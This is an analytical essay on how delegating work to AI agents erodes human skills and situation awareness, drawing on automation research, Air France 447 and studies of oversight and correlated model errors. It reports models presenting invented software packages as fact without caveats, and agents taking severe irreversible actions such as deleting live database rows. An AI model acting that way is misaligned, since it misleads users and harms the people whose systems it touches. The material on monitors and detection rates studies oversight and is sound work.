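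The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to InfoQ (2026). The assistant did not save them significant time, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The quiz tested debugging, code reading and concepts, the skills people need in order to check AI-written code. It left out writing code, which AI can easily do. The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more, which is consistent with Bainbridge's point about feedback.

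The average conceals large differences between people who used the assistant in different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted them into six patterns:

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
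| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own pattern, so keen or able programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations. If the pattern is real, however, it is hard to infer skill loss from the amount of work people delegate. The two top scorers began by having the assistant write their code, as did the people who scored 39%. The lowest scorers went back and forth with the assistant more than most, but used it to get the problem solved.

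The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so it measured what people learned in one sitting, not what they would know after a year on the job. The assistant was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, because users of an agent don't even have to think about what to ask.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. They randomly gave some students an agent that edited their code directly, and the rest a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students didn't know they would later be asked questions about their own code. Those with the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but understood their code much less well, by more than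 0.8 standard deviations. When all the students then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, although they started with better code. Among students whose first versions had been equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

The students' background knowledge affected how well they did the first task with the chatbot but not with an agent, though it still predicted how well they understood the result. An employer who judges staff by what they produce with an agent may therefore be unable to tell who could find a fault in it. Anthropic's research on Claude Code users suggests a similar pattern in real work. Sessions succeeded more often when the user had more expertise in the subject, but intermediate and expert users differed only modestly.

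Balepur and colleagues found that even students who approved the agent's edits file by file understood less than the average student who had worked with the chatbot. These reviewers averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for students who accepted edits automatically by typing the next prompt. But only 13 students fell into these two groups, and the reviewers knew more to begin with.

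There are signs that the loss lasts beyond the session. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The unaided students had also spent one and a half times as long on the tasks, which may explain some of their advantage. Remembering a line of code is also a much smaller skill than diagnosing a fault.

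Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in school mathematics. In their field experiment, published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, pupils practised with an AI and then took an exam without it. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse in the exam than pupils who had never had one. A second version that gave hints instead of answers reduced this harm, which *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) also stresses. Because Bastani's team varied the design of the AI, their result is better evidence than Shen and Tamkin's six patterns that the way people use AI affects what they learn.

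Not every study finds harm. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites one in which 69 learners aged 10 to 17 used a code generator without any damage to their learning. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they read less documentation and stepped through code with a debugger less often, but that they found and fixed bugs, and solved hard problems on their own, about as much as before. They may be keeping the skills that matter and dropping the tedious work. Or they may now fix bugs by asking the AI, in which case they would fix as many as before without practicing the skill themselves.

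### What users say about their learning

The largest body of contrary evidence is a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 and linked to its users' records. Of the roughly 9,700 people in the linked sample, 68% said they learn more with AI, and that figure barely varied with the share of their sessions that was automated. A smaller majority, 57%, said AI had made their skills more valuable, and people who delegated heavily said so more often.

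Anthropic warns that these are self-assessments, and that skills can erode even as they become more valuable and their owner reports learning more. An engineer who learns a lot about directing agents while forgetting how to trace a memory leak would truthfully answer yes to the survey question. Respondents also had to estimate what they would have learned without AI, which nobody observes. They were frequent Claude users who had agreed to answer, so the sample would exclude people who stopped using it because they felt they were getting worse at their jobs.

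Self-reports of learning can be informative. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group with AI correctly reported learning less. The students studied by Balepur and colleagues also recognised that the agent left them with a weaker understanding, and their ratings tracked their actual scores. But Shen and Tamkin's programmers had just taken a quiz, and Balepur's students were judging a single program they had just built. A Claude user who always has Claude available rarely sees so clearly what they can do alone. In an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, some worried about losing deeper technical competence or becoming less able to supervise the AI.

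The survey is therefore modest evidence against a large and obvious loss of learning among heavy delegators, but it reveals very little about slow or unnoticed losses. To settle the question, researchers would have to test people without AI and link the scores to their usage records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes how separate these two kinds of data now are and argues that researchers could join them with existing instruments.

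### Riding on old skills

Even a complete failure to train new people can take years to show. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators who now monitored them. Later generations of operators could not be expected to have the same skills, so the arrangement would fail once the former manual operators retired.

Hands-on experience can disappear from a company slowly as supervisors leave. Suppose a company has 100 supervisors, all of whom used to do the work by hand. Each year 10% of the supervisors leave, and their replacements have never done it by hand. Of the original group, 90 remain after one year, about 59 after five years (100 × 0.9⁵), and about 35 after ten.

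If the veterans caught 60% of the system's failures and the newcomers 30%, the average detection rate would be 57% after one year, 48% after five and 40% after ten. Even if the company had delegated all of the work in the first month, a test a year later would show a drop of only three percentage points, which the company could easily attribute to chance. A first few years without a clear decline would therefore not prove that delegation was safe.

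The decline could be faster than in the example, which assumes that veterans forget nothing. Evidence from pilots makes that assumption doubtful. Hiring more staff would speed up the decline too. If the company also doubled its staff over the five years by hiring people who had never done the work by hand, veterans would make up about 30% of its supervisors instead of 59%.

Anthropic's hiring shows another way the supply of experienced people can shrink. Wilmers and colleagues report that since early 2025 the junior share of its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of its technical staff from 21% to 14%. The company tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than before, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), so these figures reflect a change in whom it hires. They call for some caution because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to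 the public, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of outside researchers who questioned the report's motives and framing.

Hiring fewer juniors should protect oversight at Anthropic in the short run. Its new staff mostly arrive with experience, much of it presumably from before agents did the coding, so the decline in the worked example would hardly appear there. But those people learned their trade as juniors somewhere, and if every company hires only people trained elsewhere, the industry will eventually run short of experienced staff. The shortage would come years later and largely affect employers who had no part in the decision to hire fewer juniors.

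It is less clear whether other employers are doing the same and, if they are, whether AI is the cause. The US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* describes a sudden drop in hiring of early-career workers, compared with older workers in the same industries, when ChatGPT came out. The paper attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025 to changes in monetary policy, but concludes that these changes cannot explain the rapid decline in hiring at the firms most exposed to AI. The timing still casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since few companies can have reorganised their work around it so soon.

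Juniors who do get hired may learn less from their colleagues. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask anyone how to implement something or which library to use, and asked senior staff only about conventions, business rules and design. Those conversations may well be better, but a junior who skips the basic questions may also miss the knowledge needed to follow the answers to the harder ones.

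### Keeping skills in use

Aviation treats lack of practice as a safety matter. Casner and colleagues note that pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thought. Regulators thus require more frequent practice for skills that fade faster. Nobody sets a similar limit for engineers who approve an agent's changes to a payment system.

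Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. The equivalent for programmers would be regularly doing some work without AI. Practice in which part of the work is still automated may not be enough. Casner and colleagues think that steering by hand while following the flight director's commands probably fails to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp. Similarly, the students who reviewed an agent's code file by file still understood it less well than those who wrote their own. None of these studies measured how much unaided work is enough, so an employer would have to start with a guess and test people's skills.

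Simulators are useful for practising skills that people rarely use in real work. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain thinking skills. The simulators need not be elaborate. Bainbridge wrote that simple pictures are adequate for teaching people to recognise some faults, provided that the fault shows in a steady reading. To learn to recognise faults that show up as changes over time, people need a simulator with changing readings.

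The choice of faults also matters. Pilots who said their airline's training included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better in Casner's three failures than those who did not, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar cases. For programmers, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes an exercise in which students repair deliberately faulty AI code. Students said it helped them practise debugging and understanding code, including bugs unlike those they usually make. This is only their opinion, but an employer could easily run the exercise and vary the bugs.

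Newcomers need something other than refreshers. Casner and colleagues' advice applies to pilots who have already mastered the skill, and they warn that cutting back initial training could invalidate their findings. For people still learning, the best-supported remedy is an AI that gives hints instead of answers, because Bastani's team tested it in a field experiment. Asking the AI for explanations looks promising in Shen and Tamkin's data, but participants weren't assigned to do it. Learners may not choose either method on their own. Balepur and colleagues' students knew that the agent left them understanding less but preferred it because it was quick and easy, so teachers and employers will probably have to set aside time for the slower methods.

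## Losing track of the work and taking over

An engineer who regularly works without AI may keep every skill they need and still not know what an agent did to their code this morning. Bainbridge treated this lack of current knowledge as a separate problem from fading skill. Researchers now call such knowledge situation awareness, which means a person's understanding of what a system is doing and what it will do next. People build up much less of it by watching a process than by controlling it, which becomes a problem when they have to take over.

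Skill fades over months, but someone who hands over a task at lunchtime may have lost track of it by evening, and may catch up with half an hour's reading. A rise in the automated share of work in usage logs might come years before a workforce's skills visibly declined, and so could warn of the decline. But people lose track of the current state of work as soon as they delegate it, so the rise could at best record that loss as it happened.

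### What the person in control knows

Bainbridge described this knowledge as the results of thinking that operators have already done, such as predictions about the process and decisions about what to do next. She distinguished it from the short-term memory that holds a telephone number. In the steelworks she studied, the operator who allocated electricity among the furnaces might already have worked out which furnace's power to cut if the half-hour's allowance ran short. Someone who had just walked in could read every furnace's power off the panel but would not have that plan.

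Working this out takes time, which is why operators on manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes early, while a colleague still had the process under control. When an automated plant raises an alarm, nobody has been controlling the process by hand, and the operator may not have 15 minutes to spare. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who must act quickly can act only on minimum information. She also cited the researchers Ephrath and Young, who remarked that switching from monitoring to controlling itself takes time, even when operators choose when to do it.

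A takeover works only if the person notices the fault, understands it and corrects it before it causes irreversible harm. Poor monitoring means the person takes longer to notice the fault, and lost skill means they take longer to understand and correct it. Even a skilled person takes longer to understand a fault if they have not been following the work.

Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time operators have. If they can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. With less time, they may be able to "buy time" with a response they have practised so often that it needs little thought. This requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and engineers who understand the possible failures well enough to cover every kind. Where the response involves more separate actions than a person can make in time, she wanted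 the machine to perform some of them.

### Experiments on automation failure

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The help ranged from none to full automation, in which the program made every decision. When the program failed and everyone had to decide alone, people who had relied on full automation took longer than people who had worked without it. The slowdown was smaller for those who had kept some control.

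Endsley and Kiris also questioned the participants about their situation. Under full automation, people took in the basic facts about as well as the others did, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the task. This fits Bainbridge's point that operators remember conclusions more than readings. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people received information passively instead of working with it. The drawback they found was a delay, though, which does little harm when h is long.

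Onnasch, Wickens, Li and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But higher degrees of automation also led to worse situation awareness, and to worse performance when the automation failed. These costs seemed most likely to appear once the machine began choosing what to do instead of only helping people interpret information. By that standard, a tool that summarises error logs is on the safer side of the boundary, while an agent that reads the logs and changes the program is well past it. Because the experiments used different tasks, they are better evidence for the general trend than for an exact boundary.

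More automation helps during routine work but makes failures harder to recover from, so its net effect depends on how often the system fails. Suppose it saves five minutes in every hour of normal running but adds two hours to the recovery from each failure. It then breaks even at one failure in every 24 hours of running. If failures are rarer, it saves time overall, even though people have become worse at taking over. This calculation doesn't hold when a slow recovery does harm beyond the lost time.

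Automation can also improve a person's grasp of events. Bainbridge cites Ephrath and Young's finding that people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They reported planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots from moment-to-moment control to think about other things.

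People thus seem to think less about what the machine handles and have more attention for what it doesn't. This trade-off is good if the trouble arises outside the machine's tasks. Bainbridge also cites Enstrom and Rouse's condition that the person must know which tasks the computer is dealing with and how. Otherwise, she writes, the same problems arise as in human teams with no clear allocation of responsibility.

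### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described what had happened in its 2012 final report.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in charge. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer matched, so the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic throttle soon did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

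The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. Within seconds his colleague remarked that they had lost the speed readings. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they had stalled, and so never tried to recover.

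The captain's part in this supports Bainbridge best. She had warned that calling a more experienced colleague only passes the problem to someone else, and the captain had missed the climb that explained what he now saw. The co-pilots could not tell him what had happened because they did not know. He had less than three minutes to understand the situation, while the operators she described allowed themselves a quarter of an hour on a plant that was running normally.

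The case is weaker for the co-pilots. They had been discussing the weather and had altered course slightly a few minutes before the failure, so they weren't just watching. They noticed the failure at once. A crew flying by hand would have lost the airspeed readings too, and much of what the co-pilots failed to understand happened after they took over.

Several other causes had little to do with losing track. The co-pilots had not acquired some of the skills they needed, because they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. No display clearly showed that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed dropped so low that the system treated it as invalid, and it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions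 and kept control. The accident therefore shows how little time a crew may have to take over, but it cannot show how much of this crew's confusion came from having had an autopilot.

### More work than anyone can follow

People who use coding agents more often struggle with how much work they have to understand than with how little time they have to act. They seldom have only four minutes to fix a problem. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents at Anthropic did six hours of work for every employee hour in August 2026. That volume alone makes it hard for people to know the current state of the work they have delegated.

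박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes how the researchers calculated the six-to-one ratio. For agent hours, they counted only sessions that employees ran interactively, including the hours of subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task. For human hours, they multiplied the number of employees by 40 hours a week. One instruction that sets ten subagents working for an hour therefore adds ten agent hours, so the ratio doesn't mean that each employee watches six agents all day. The count of agent hours leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, which suggests that it includes shorter ones and overstates the work done. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one.

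Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents also spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. A company may see this as lost output, but it is partly reassuring for human oversight, since an agent does no damage while it waits.

But a person who answers a waiting agent is often returning to work they left some time ago, and each return is a small takeover. Suppose someone runs eight agents that each need an answer once an hour, and it takes five minutes to recall a task and see what has changed. Catching up would take 40 minutes of every hour. Allowing one minute per task would save 32 of those minutes, but they would make all eight decisions knowing much less about each task. They might do this even though nobody is forcing them to hurry, and it would cause no visible problem.

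Reading everything is no solution. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take by converting the agents' output into words and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software and its failures, picked out the figures for several departments in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026):

| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
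|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

As Hochstein points out, a week has only 168 hours. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would get through about 2.4% of the output. This estimate could be wrong in either direction, because much of the output may not need reading, but checking code takes far longer than reading prose at 250 words a minute. Even if only a tenth of the output needed reading, reading it once would fill the working week.

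Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, which is managing agents through tasks such as planning for them, reviewing their work or building dashboards to monitor them. An automated classifier identified chats about this work from 2,000 one-line summaries. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that their share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein gives 29% for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. Because these are shares of sessions, they don't measure how much of the working day people spend supervising. Some employees also delegate supervision to agents, for example by having one agent review another's output or sort requests from the others.

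Hochstein interprets this using cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that grew up in the early 1980s, when Bainbridge was writing. Its central idea is that new automation changes the work people do and creates some new kinds of work. He is particularly interested in an engineer's complaint that agents ask for attention with the same urgency whatever the problem, like a child who sounds as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with an older paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and others on what would make automation a good "team player". They argued that a machine working with people needs some model of what those people know and are trying to do. Agents without one can't judge when an interruption is worthwhile.

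Better ranking of requests would help with the juice boxes, but it would help less with the errors that matter most for oversight, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably present its next request as routine. Hochstein also notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If keeping them busy doesn't matter, the simplest remedy is to run fewer agents at once.

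Bainbridge anticipated a drawback of dashboards and summaries. Citing research on memory, she noted that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. She wondered how much operators would learn about a process from displays so well designed that they could take everything in without thinking, and wrote that it would be ironic if the most convenient display turned out not to be the best. A summary of an agent's morning of work could likewise give its reader the result without the reasons they would need if the result proved wrong. Bainbridge offered her point as speculation, and applying it to AI agents is also speculative.

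She also mentions displays designed to help operators who are interrupted partway through a sequence. An agent's request could do the same by showing what the user last decided, what has changed since, and what depends on the answer. That would shorten u without requiring the user to read the full output.

### How other companies lose track

Anthropic's staff are unusually heavy users of AI, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. The interviews can therefore show how people lose track of work but not how often. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) retells many of the cases in Chinese.

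A project manager at a construction company used to phone each site every morning to ask about progress, then write a daily report for the client. An agent now does this, and the manager spends the time talking to clients about more important questions. The morning calls resemble the early arrival of Bainbridge's operators. A manager who has spoken to every site may know which foreman sounded worried, a detail that a progress report could easily omit. But like Johannsen and Rouse's pilots, the manager has gained the freedom to think about larger problems. Whether this gain outweighs the loss would depend on how often a site has trouble that isn't in the report.

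In another case, a chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. Someone who builds a forecast by hand chooses each assumption and so has a fair chance of remembering it when conditions change, while someone who receives a finished forecast has to look for the assumptions in it. The officer did catch the error, which shows that a person with enough knowledge can sometimes find a mistake without knowing how the forecast was built.

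The person who lacks the history may also be a colleague. According to 虎嗅网, some heavy users passed seven-page AI-written instructions to their IT teams. Such a text takes seconds to send, but the recipient may need more than ten minutes to work out what the sender wants. Asking the sender would normally save time, but if the sender has barely read the text, the recipient may have to piece together a request that nobody fully thought through.

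### When someone has to take over

Knowing the current state of the work matters least when people can pause it, reverse it or run it again. If an agent spoils a draft or an analysis, the user can restore the earlier version and start again without knowing how far the agent had got. They don't need to find out what went wrong right away, or at all. In terms of the race, h is so long that a slow u hardly matters. Much office work is like this, and people who delegate it may lose track of it completely with little harm.

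An agent can also do things that no one can undo, such as sending an email, publishing a password or deleting the only copy of a file. Pausing helps only if it comes before the action. Other mistakes are reversible at first but gradually become irreversible. If an agent introduces an error into a billing program, an engineer can undo the change within minutes on the first day. Three weeks later, the company has sent wrong invoices, and colleagues have built further changes on top of the faulty one. Correcting those invoices and changes would then be harder than restoring the old code.

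Evidence from Anthropic's own code is somewhat reassuring. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had added to the same part of the codebase in the same month. 박정환 reports no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted the two kinds of code. However, engineers chose which code to give to agents and may have kept the hardest parts for themselves. People also revert only the faults they notice, so this measure would miss the errors that weak oversight lets through. Each engineer now commits about five times as many changes as in December 2025, so at an unchanged failure rate, people would have about five times as many failures to understand.

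Those failures are hardest to deal with when nobody knows the code. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Anthropic employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. Whoever directed an agent may therefore have moved on by the time its work breaks. In other cases, nobody may ever have understood the code. 虎嗅网 describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant, with no programming experience, who used Claude to build a program that monitors filtration rates. Users like this learned only from Claude that their programs were in Python. If the inspector's program starts giving wrong readings, the inspector may well notice, because they know filtration, but they won't know how the program works.

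The inspector could ask an AI to explain the code and repair it. This will often work, and a steel furnace operator had no similar way to find out what had happened in the last half hour. Bainbridge thought, however, that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly, and with less coordination, than operators who can work out the sequence of actions themselves. The inspector could accept a slower response if the plant can check filtration some other way in the meantime. They would also have to judge whether the repair was right, and could do so only by its results.

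Some companies have anticipated this problem and delegated less. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard with AI, but gave up the idea after working out what maintaining it would involve, since existing software cost only $30 to $100 a month. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the feature because it had no support staff who could help customers in those languages.

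## How AI and human failures differ, and when weaker oversight does harm

When people stop watching a machine or forget how to do its job, they cause damage only if the machine fails and they miss the failure. The damage depends on how often the machine fails and what its failures look like. AI models differ in both respects from the plants Bainbridge described and from the people whose work they take over.

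### Three kinds of failure

The control systems of Bainbridge's day followed fixed rules set by their designers. They failed when a part broke or the rules did not suit the conditions. A sudden breakdown was fairly easy to notice, but the controller could mask a slow fault. Human operators fail through fatigue, gaps in knowledge and slips, such as turning the dial next to the right one. Their errors vary from person to person, so a colleague has a fair chance of noticing them.

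| | Plant automation | Human operators | Current AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | A broken part or an unsuitable rule | Fatigue, slips, gaps in knowledge | A guess presented as fact |
| How it appears | Often an alarm, unless the controller compensates | Sometimes an obvious slip, sometimes nothing | Fluent output that looks like correct output |
| Where to expect it | Conditions the designers did not plan for | Tiring or unfamiliar tasks | Hard to predict from how difficult a task seems |
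| Who else makes the same error | Every plant of the same design | Usually few colleagues | Many users of the model, and often other models |

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested how plausible a model's errors can look. It gave 17 freely downloadable models 270 programming requests, nearly all impossible to satisfy as written, such as requests to use a software package that does not exist. The models gave false answers in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. Two-thirds of the false answers carried no caveat, and 43% were code that would run normally, with the falsehood only in the comments or explanation. One model described an imaginary package for cleaning up text from website visitors as a Microsoft library, which would give most readers little reason to check. Dasu and colleagues wrote the requests to mislead the models, so the 54% figure does not show how often models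 give false answers in ordinary work.

The same models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but went along with a correctly spelled fictional one 94% of the time. A programmer who knew the packages well enough to spot the misspelling would probably also have doubted a name they had never seen. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a model answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that models from several companies still fail some tasks that people find easy.

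This unevenness makes it hard to know what to check. A manager can usually assume that an employee who does difficult work well will also do easy work well, and can focus on checking the difficult work. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such intuitions are badly wrong for AI, because models lack some of the abilities that produce human performance. An overseer who mainly checks the parts of an agent's work that look hard may therefore miss errors in the parts that look easy.

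A single error can also reach many people. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five recent models from four companies. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions referred to packages that did not exist, and all five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registers such a name and puts malicious code behind it could reach several companies' customers at once. Such registrations have been rare so far, with about 1% of the invented names acquiring an owner within six months. Most invented names are also shared by fewer models than the 104. In the older study that Churilov replicated, 81% of the invented names appeared in only one model's output, though all of that model's users could still run into the same name.

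Models share errors on more than package names. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

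Some wrong answers are tempting enough that people would choose them too, but people seem to differ from each other much more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human and AI forecasters answered different questions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific paper reviews, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers.

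### Counting the failures that get through

The number of failures that nobody catches is:

uncaught failures = actions × failure rate × (1 − detection rate)

The figures below are invented, except that 13.6% is the detection rate of Anthropic's testers.

| Actions | Failure rate | Detection rate | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 13.6% | 1.7 |
| 6,000 | 0.2% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
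| 1,000 | 2% | 13.6% | 17.3 |

Oversight is much worse in the second row than in the first, but far fewer failures get through because the system fails a tenth as often. Even with no oversight, only two failures would get through.

But people tend to give a reliable system more to do. The improvement disappears once the number of actions grows about 5.8-fold, and with six times as many actions, about ten failures get through again. Growth on that scale is realistic, since agents at Anthropic already work six hours for every employee hour, although an hour of work is not the same as an action.

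In the last row, the failure rate has gone back up, perhaps because the company switched to a new model or gave its agents an unfamiliar kind of work. Overseers who once would have stopped ten of the 20 failures now stop fewer than three. Weaker oversight did little damage while the system was reliable, so nobody had much reason to look for it.

The formula also shows that a small decline in good oversight can increase missed failures by a larger factor than a large decline in poor oversight. When detection falls from 50% to 13.6%, the share of failures that get through rises 1.7-fold, from 50% to 86.4%. When detection falls from 99% to 95%, the share rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%.

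The formula ignores severity, counting an overwritten scratch file and a deleted customer database as one failure each. Estimating total harm requires multiplying the number of uncaught failures of each kind by the average harm they cause, then adding the results. The 1.7 failures in the second row do more total harm than the ten in the first if they are, on average, more than 5.8 times as harmful. That could easily happen, since a company is more likely to give a reliable agent access to its live systems.

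The flagged Claude Code sessions that Anthropic graded provide some evidence on severity. The scale ran from 0, for fully reversible harm confined to the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and actions scoring 7 or higher counted as severe. Severe actions appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions where an automated check reviewed the actions instead. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only replacing human review with automated review, not removing review altogether.

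Shared errors can do more harm than unrelated errors with the same average rate. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 0.1% chance per year of a certain payroll error. If their errors are unrelated, about one company a year has the problem, and its accountants fix it. If all 1,000 use the same model and always have the error together, nothing goes wrong in 999 years out of 1,000, but in the other year every payroll is wrong at once. The average is still one company per year, but no one has the staff to repair 1,000 payrolls in a week. However, a model's maker can sometimes fix a shared error for everyone as soon as one customer reports it.

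### The aviation record

US air travel became much safer in the decades after 1983, even though flight decks became far more automated and, as Strauch found, pilots kept failing to monitor their automatic throttles. This is a serious objection to treating weaker oversight as proof of growing harm, and the formula shows how oversight can weaken while safety improves.

Accident counts leave out the failures that crews caught, so the record does not show that pilots' oversight stopped mattering. If there were ten million flights a year and one in 10,000 had a failure that needed a pilot's rescue, crews would face 1,000 such failures a year. There would be one accident a year if they handled 99.9% of them, and ten if they handled 99%. These numbers are made up, but they show how an excellent record could depend heavily on pilots whom outsiders might think redundant.

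Aviation also has safeguards that most users of AI lack, such as thorough accident investigations and simulator training for failures that crews may never face. Even so, fixed-rule automation can repeat one error across a fleet. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the same automatic system responded to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide, which they could do because nobody could overlook the crashes, whereas nobody may ever notice an outdated assumption in a financial forecast.

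The aviation record is therefore good evidence that harm can fall while operators get worse at their jobs, but it only weakly supports expecting the same with AI.

### When a second checker helps

Adding a second checker sounds like an easy way to raise the detection rate, but it helps only if the second catches failures that the first misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same false claims, and it applies to any two checkers. If they miss fractions m₁ and m₂ of the failures, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

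share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose two checkers review the same 1,000 failures, and one misses 10% of them while the other misses 5%. If their misses are unrelated, five failures get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, about 25 do. If the better checker misses only cases that the other also misses, 50 get through, the same number as with the better checker alone.

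Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers allows this calculation for people and an automated check, because both judged the same dangerous commands. The check caught 937 of them and the people caught 143. Both caught 137, the check alone caught 800, people alone caught 6, and 110 got past both. People caught 13.6% of all the commands. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about the same share of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16 instead of 6.

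The shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce if each command was a separate test. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If the vendor reused a few commands, one that got past both people and the check could explain much of the gap.

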